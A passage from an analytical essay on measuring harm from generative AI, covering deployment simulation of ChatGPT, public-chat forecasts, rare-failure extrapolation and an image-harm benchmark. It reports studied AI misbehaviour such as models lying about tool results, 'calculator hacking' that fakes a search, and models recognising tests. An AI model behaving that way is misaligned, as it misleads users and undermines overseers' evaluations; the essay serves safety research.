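w(x)^t × p(x)

where p(x) is its share in the original model. If an unusual style makes up 1% of outputs and people are twice as likely to publish it as anything else, its share among generated outputs grows to 24% after five rounds and 91% after ten. An output that nobody publishes disappears after one.

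*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a more realistic version, in which users see several outputs each round and the model is retrained on the ones they pick. Users tend to pick outputs with a higher "reward", a number that represents their preferences. The paper proves that the model's expected reward increases each round until it produces only the highest-reward outputs the original model could produce. Curated retraining therefore has much the same effect as deliberately training a model on human preferences, but without using any ratings. Mixing in real data every round can keep the process stable and preserve variety. In experiments with small images, the process also amplified biases in the selection rule.

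The proof assumes that each model learns its training data perfectly and that everyone shares the same fixed preferences. On the web, many models and users contribute, much of the material is still human-made, and developers filter it before training, so the effect should be weaker and less uniform. The preferences are also those of the people publishing, who may choose an image because it will humiliate somebody. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) dropped the assumption of honest curation and showed in experiments that malicious users could pull a model away from what other users prefer.

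### Logs that would supply the missing weights

Estimating a selection weight requires knowing how many outputs of each kind a model generated and how many of those became public. Companies have the first number in their logs, and outsiders can sometimes estimate the second.

Little published research addresses what happens after a model is released. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers covered areas that Strauss and colleagues consider high-risk in deployment, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

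Those percentages are shares of all the papers on generative AI, most of which have nothing to do with safety. A summary from the same research group, the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), wrongly treats the 4% as a share of the companies' safety research. Strauss and colleagues also identified the topics by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, so they would count a laboratory test that mentioned hospitals but miss a study of real usage logs that used none of the keywords.

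They argue that companies have the best data on deployed models and the least incentive to publish it, since it could expose them to lawsuits. They propose structured access to three kinds of data for high-risk uses: summary logs of events, detailed traces of inputs, outputs and safety interventions, and records of which model version was running. Academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Legal protection would encourage companies and researchers to take part.

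This would give the number of generated outputs but not the number published. To help count those, a company could store a digital fingerprint of every image it generates and have platforms check uploads against the list. If a product generated a million images of some kind and platforms found 2,000 of them, the selection weight for that kind of image would be at least 0.2%. It could be higher, because edited images may not match their fingerprints and platforms can't check private messages on every service. Images from open-weight models running on people's own computers would not be in any log.

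Privacy is the most serious objection, because researchers most need to count the outputs that people decided not to show anyone. Removing account names isn't enough to protect their identities. Several texts in *What Claude Saw Below* mentioned the author's relatives and unpublished work, so the output alone could have identified him.

For selection weights, however, outsiders need only totals. The company or an auditor could label and match the outputs internally and release two counts for each category, which is far less intrusive than sharing conversations. Strauss and colleagues propose differential privacy for the summary logs, which adds random noise so that no single person's data noticeably changes the result. At a strict setting, the noise in a count might typically be about 14. That hardly affects a count of 10,000 but makes a count of five useless, so an auditor would need the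 exact figures for the rarest harms.

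## What different safety evaluations estimate

A company's logs show how a model behaved after its release, when any harm has already happened, but they can also help predict how the model's replacement will behave. In June 2026 OpenAI described a way to do this called deployment simulation, in which a new model regenerates the replies in past real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested the method on ChatGPT in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Deployment simulation is the strongest kind of evaluation on typical samples, because its prompts are a random sample of real use instead of a tester's ideas about what might go wrong.

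### Replaying real conversations with a new model

The method has five steps:

1. The team draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keeps each conversation up to and including that message.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. The team runs an automated audit over the new replies to find kinds of misbehaviour it was not yet tracking.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour, the team fixes the instructions for a judge model and measures the share of replies that the judge flags. That share is the forecast.
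5. After the release, the team runs the same judge on the new model's real conversations and compares the results with the forecasts.

In the earlier formula for the harmful share of generated outputs, Σ r(k)e(k), the mix of requests comes from the old conversations and the probability of a harmful reply to each kind of request comes from the new model.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, involving four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved disallowed or unsafe content, such as hate or sexual material, and most of the other nine involved dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. They forecast the rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes.

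Using real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual as a result. When the team asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from real use or from an evaluation, it labelled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as evaluations. The figure was 99% to 100% for six groups of conventional evaluations. Those groups did not include OpenAI's tests built from real user prompts, which probably look more natural.

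### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, evaluations that OpenAI already used in its system cards. They use real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. The comparison covers nine categories of disallowed content for each of three releases, or 27 cases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after the release. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts predicted it in 7 (54%).

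Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were in extremism, where none of the four models produced an unsafe reply to any test prompt, so the test predicted no change each time. Outside extremism, the simulation was right on 9 of 10 large changes and Challenging Prompts on 7. When small changes are included, the simulation was right in 17 of 24 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. An exact McNemar test on all 13 large changes, including those in extremism, gives p = 0.06, so the simulation's lead could be due to chance. Still, the extremism result shows that a fixed test set can't identify which model is worse when every model passes.

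The published rates for GPT-5.4 show where the simulation helped and where it didn't. All the figures below are flagged replies per 100,000.

| Misbehaviour | Rate for the previous model | Simulated forecast | Rate after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
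| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Over all 60 forecasts, 20 for each release, the correlation between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. Common kinds of misbehaviour tend to stay common, so a forecast made without a simulation would also have had a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption that rates would not change from the previous model.

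On the team's preregistered scoring rule, the simulation was no better overall than the no-change assumption (p = 0.66). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. The comparison across the 11 categories has its own selection effect, because it includes only categories where the no-change forecast was wrong by at least that factor.

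OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. Assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Tools are the hardest part to copy, because a model that can edit files or send messages could do real damage during the test. In a separate experiment with OpenAI employees' coding sessions, the team had another model imitate the tools' responses. A judge model asked to pick the real session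 from each pair chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The audit in the third step has had one success. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit would have found it before that model's release, even though nobody was looking for it. This is useful evidence, but it comes from a single, fairly common behaviour.

The comparison after release tests whether the simulation reproduces the judge's verdicts on real traffic, not whether those verdicts are right. If the judge wrongly flags 10 harmless replies in every 100,000, it will do so both before and after release, so the forecast will look accurate. Yet for a category with a true rate of 5 in 100,000, two thirds of the flags would be false.

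### Conversations outside the sampling frame

The sample left out Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding product Codex, and the API, through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. It also left out employees' conversations, conversations with file attachments, and all users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues note that their rates best represent the traffic they sampled from. They don't examine whether people who set out to misuse the model are more common in the excluded traffic.

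There is good reason to suspect that abusive requests are more likely than others to fall outside the sampling frame. Someone who knows a request is abusive has an obvious motive to use a Temporary Chat or opt out of data use. Anyone who wants thousands of outputs will probably use the API. A request to alter a photograph of a real person would also be excluded if the upload counts as an attachment.

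However, most people who opt out probably just want privacy, and companies that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise may well have less misuse than average. Many people who make abusive requests also don't try to hide them. Even in the filtered traffic, the judge flagged about 12 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.4 as sexual content involving minors.

Suppose the excluded traffic makes up a fifth of all replies and some kind of misuse is ten times as common there as in the rest. The overall rate would then be 2.8 times the forecast. The comparison after release wouldn't reveal the error, because the team applied the same exclusions to the new model's conversations. If OpenAI's safety filters also run on the excluded traffic, the company could compare how often they trigger there and in the included traffic. Publishing only the ratio of those two rates would answer much of the question of how far the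 exclusions skew the forecast, without exposing any conversation.

A release can also change what people ask for, as Grok's image-editing feature did on X. Williams and colleagues warn that their results shouldn't reassure anyone about sudden changes in what a model can do. Rates also changed without a new release, and for the typical category they varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's updates to the product's instructions may explain part of that variation.

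The simulation also has little chance of finding very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it. They write that traditional evaluations "remain crucial for stress-testing and capturing tail risks". OpenAI likewise calls the method "a complement to, not a replacement for" adversarial testing, and says it can't find failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

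OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) lists deployment simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, agreed in November 2026, in which Transluce researchers will work at OpenAI and examine whether its alignment evaluations capture behaviours such as deception.

### Public conversations as a substitute

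WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations, is a rough substitute for ChatGPT's logs, which most outside researchers will never see. Its creators gathered the conversations in 2023 and 2024 by giving people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish what they wrote.

Williams and colleagues had each of three GPT-5-series models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations. Forecasts from these replies of how often a model would misbehave were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

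Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* Their forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate 95% of the time, and the correlation between forecasts and real rates was 0.65. This accuracy is enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but a forecast of 10 per 100,000 could mean a real rate anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely connected with tools and long tasks as for the others. This isn't surprising, since two thirds of the WildChat conversations contained no more than two messages from the user.

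WildChat has selection effects too. Sheahan and Carroll point out that people who agreed to share their conversations may have avoided sensitive subjects. The forecasts were still useful, at least for ordinary conversation. But the real rates used to check them came from the same filtered ChatGPT traffic, so the people most intent on misuse may be missing from both WildChat and that traffic.

Because WildChat is public, researchers can use it to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked an OpenAI model to flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. For those models, the ranking based on flagged replies was nearly identical to the Petri ranking (a rank correlation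 of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll aren't sure why. Ordinary mistakes might predict serious misbehaviour, or Petri's overall scores might mostly reflect ordinary mistakes. If the second explanation is right, the agreement is weak evidence about rare, serious failures.

### Forecasting the worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a harmful output, rather than recording whether it did. A thousand queries might all produce harmless answers in a test, even though some were much more likely to fail than others. The researchers use the pattern among the highest probabilities to estimate how likely the worst query in a much larger set would be to fail.

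The raw probabilities are awkward to extrapolate, because nearly all of them are crowded near zero. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each one into a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

where log is the natural logarithm. The score rises with p, and it spreads out the tiny values. A p of one in a million has a score of −2.63, and a p of one in 10,000 has a score of −2.22.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, the highest values from many different distributions follow one of a few standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the pattern named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel, for which the logarithm of S falls in a straight line at high scores:

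log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. They estimate a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test.

To extrapolate, let Q(n) be the score that only one query in n exceeds. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so

log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b

Since log(1/n) = −log n, rearranging gives

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The last line of the published derivation has −b where the version here has +b. The −b doesn't follow from the line before it and looks like a misprint. The final step turns the score back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

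Suppose a tester measures 1,000 queries, and that the line passes through the first two rows below. The last two rows are the forecast.

| Share of queries | n | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Top 0.1% | 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Top 0.01% | 10,000 | −1.81 | about 1 in 460 |
| Top 0.001% | 100,000 | −1.41 | about 1 in 60 |

Every tenfold increase in n adds the same amount to the score. The worst of 1,000 queries would need thousands of attempts to produce a harmful output, but someone who found the worst of 100,000 and tried it 100 times would have about an 81% chance of getting one. The misprinted formula has the wrong sign for b, which would change the forecast in the last row from 1.7% to 99.6%.

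Jones and colleagues use the same line to calculate three kinds of risk. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries with an elicitation probability above some threshold, such as 50%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers each query once. With enough queries, the aggregate risk can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce a harmful output.

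### How far the forecasts can be trusted

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst-query risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

Across all the sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were extremely small, so even an error that large might not change a decision about release. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve.

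In most of the experiments, p was the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence. A researcher can calculate this from the model's token probabilities without generating thousands of answers. But a model can word the same dangerous information in many other ways, so these values understate the chance of a harmful answer. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full answers to each query and checked them for a key word. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would have a p above 50%.

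The method assumes that test queries and queries after release come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and note that their simulated misusers don't adapt. Real misusers drop wordings that fail, build on those that come close, and share the ones that work.

Suppose the forecast in the table is exactly right for the tester's queries. Then 100,000 such queries, answered once each, would have about a one in ten chance of producing at least one harmful output. Now suppose one user finds a wording that works 20% of the time and posts it online, and 1% of the 100,000 queries are copies of it. Those 1,000 copies would produce about 200 harmful outputs. The tester could not have predicted this from the ten highest scores in the original test, because the new wording didn't come from the distribution the tester sampled.

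A larger test wouldn't solve the problem unless it included people trying to break the model. Jones and colleagues suggest running the forecasts continuously on live traffic, where the highest recent values of p would show how close the model was to failing. That would help with gradual changes, but a wording that people copy from each other could spread between forecast updates.

### Scoring how useful a harmful image is

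Both methods classify each output as either harmful or not, but a person choosing an image to publish cares about how well it will serve their purpose. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to measuring that. It tests images that contain nothing violent or sexual but are dangerous because of what someone could do with them, such as a forged record or a diagram that makes a dangerous procedure easier to follow.

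They gave 669 prompts to 11 image generators. Three AI judges rated each image from 1 to 5 on how fully it realised the harmful request and how usable it was for the harmful purpose. The usability rating depends partly on whether the text is readable and the parts fit together. On 300 images that people also rated, the AI scores closely matched the human ones, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.94 for the two harm ratings and a third rating of how well the image followed the prompt.

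| Generator | Requests refused | Average usability of the images (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 5.38% | 4.20 |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 1.05% | 4.18 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 2.54% | 4.06 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 2.54% | 3.73 |
| Wan 2.7 Image | 0.45% | 3.46 |

GPT Image 2 refused 36 of the 669 requests, the most of the 11 generators, and Wan 2.7 Image refused the fewest, with three. Ranking by refusals therefore makes GPT Image 2 the safest and Wan the least safe. Ranking by how usable the images are to a forger reverses that order, because GPT Image 2's extra refusals removed only about 5% of its images and the rest were considerably more useful than Wan's.

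Usability was strongly correlated with how well a generator followed prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across the 11 models. Some of this correlation comes from how the images were scored, because the same judges rated both qualities and an image that closely follows a harmful request will usually be more harmful. The correlation doesn't show that better generators must be more dangerous, since a better generator could also refuse more of these requests.

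Filters that check finished images may miss many of these outputs. Five existing safety detectors caught between 1.6% and 44% of 500 harmful images when given only the image. A new method by Zhu and colleagues, which checks for each harmful function separately, caught 90.8%. It raised no false alarms on 200 harmless images, but this is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5%, a rate that would flag many harmless images on a popular product.

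FVH-Bench still describes the average image, not the one a forger would choose. All the refusal rates are whole multiples of 1/669, which suggests that each generator made one image per prompt. Forged evidence had the lowest average usability of the five functions tested, at 3.57, but a forger may need only one good image. If the scores for images from the same prompt had a standard deviation of 0.5, picking the best of 12 would raise the average score to about 4.4. Nobody has published that standard deviation, but Zhu and colleagues could estimate it by generating several images for some of the prompts.

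One judge should pick the best image and a different judge should score it, so that the first judge's mistakes don't inflate the measured gain from selection. A high usability score doesn't prove that an image would deceive anyone. Zhu and colleagues measured apparent usefulness, and they note that their prompts don't represent how often people make such requests.

### Adversarial prompts with one output each

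Critics have complained for years that safety evaluations reveal too little about real harm. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, argue that testing a model's outputs is only the first of three layers of evaluation, and that evaluators should also study how people use the system and how it affects society. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, reviewed more than 200 evaluations published up to December 2023 and found that most examined outputs in isolation.

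The separate criticism that evaluations rely on typical samples is only partly true. OpenAI's system cards, its Challenging Prompts and FVH-Bench all use prompts that are far from typical. But most such tests then use the model's first output instead of selecting from several.

Choosing difficult prompts doesn't correct for this, and it adds another distortion. GPT-5.4's results on Challenging Prompts bear little relation to its rates in real conversations.

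| Category | Unsafe replies to Challenging Prompts | Unsafe replies per 100,000 in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |

The rate on Challenging Prompts was about 60 times the real rate for sexual content but more than 1,200 times the real rate for violence. Judging by the test results, violence would seem much more common than sexual content, but in practice sexual content was eight times as common. The zero for wrongdoing also doesn't mean that the model had stopped helping with it.

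Despite these figures, adversarial prompts are still useful, because developers can use them to find and fix weaknesses even if the prompts don't match real traffic. But readers are mistaken if they treat the percentage as an estimate of harm after release.

### Which measure suits which harm

The right measure depends on how outputs turn into harm.

| How the harm arises | Example | What to measure | Method |
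|---|---|---|---|
| Every output adds a little | Invented facts in chatbot replies | Average harm per output in typical use | Deployment simulation |
| One success is enough | Working instructions for a dangerous substance | Chance of at least one success in all attempts | Repeated sampling and forecasts of the worst query |
| The most convincing item does the damage | A fake photograph of a politician | Quality of the best of n outputs | Usability scores for several outputs per prompt |
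| A few users cause or suffer most of it | Sexual deepfakes, or dependence on a chatbot | Rates per user | Counts from a company's logs |

In the first case, where each output harms only the person who reads it, the total harm is the number of outputs multiplied by the average harm per output. An average is therefore enough, and it doesn't matter which outputs people publish. After GPT-5.4's release, the judge flagged 322 of every 100,000 replies for presenting something as true that the model's own reasoning had indicated was false. At that rate, a billion replies would include about 3.2 million such cases. The average must account for severity, since an invented film title does less harm than an invented dose of medicine.

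When a single success is enough, testers could in theory multiply the average success rate by the number of attempts to get the expected number of successes, but in practice the rate is too low to measure. If a sample of 700,000 typical replies contained no harmful one, the true rate could still be as high as one in 230,000, or more than 4,000 harmful replies in a billion. Testers therefore have to sample the queries most likely to produce harmful replies many times each, or use importance sampling. They also have to consider whether the person who gets the answer could act on it, which they can't learn from counting outputs.

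The quality of the best output depends partly on how much the outputs vary, so neither the average nor the chance of a success is enough to estimate harm from the most convincing item. The number of outputs in the test should match the situation. A single output is right for a system that posts automatically, as Grok did, while a propagandist might look through hundreds in an afternoon.

Rates per output can also hide how harm is distributed among people. Suppose 10,000 users receive a million replies, of which 100 are harmful. The rate is 0.01% whether one user receives all the harmful replies or 100 users, 1% of the total, receive one each. If the harmful replies encourage a delusion, 100 in a row may do far more damage to one person than a single reply would do to each of 100 people. If they are sexual images that one user requested, a developer could stop all 100 by suspending that user's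 account.

Current deployment simulation can't distinguish these cases. It draws messages at random, so a person who sends 1,000 messages is 1,000 times as likely to appear in the sample as someone who sends one, and the judge labels only the last reply. Williams and colleagues also removed the identifiers that link conversations to accounts, which is a sensible privacy protection but makes it impossible to count users afterwards. A company could count users and still protect their privacy by internally tallying flagged replies per account before removing the identifiers, then publishing only how many accounts had one, two to ten, or more than ten.
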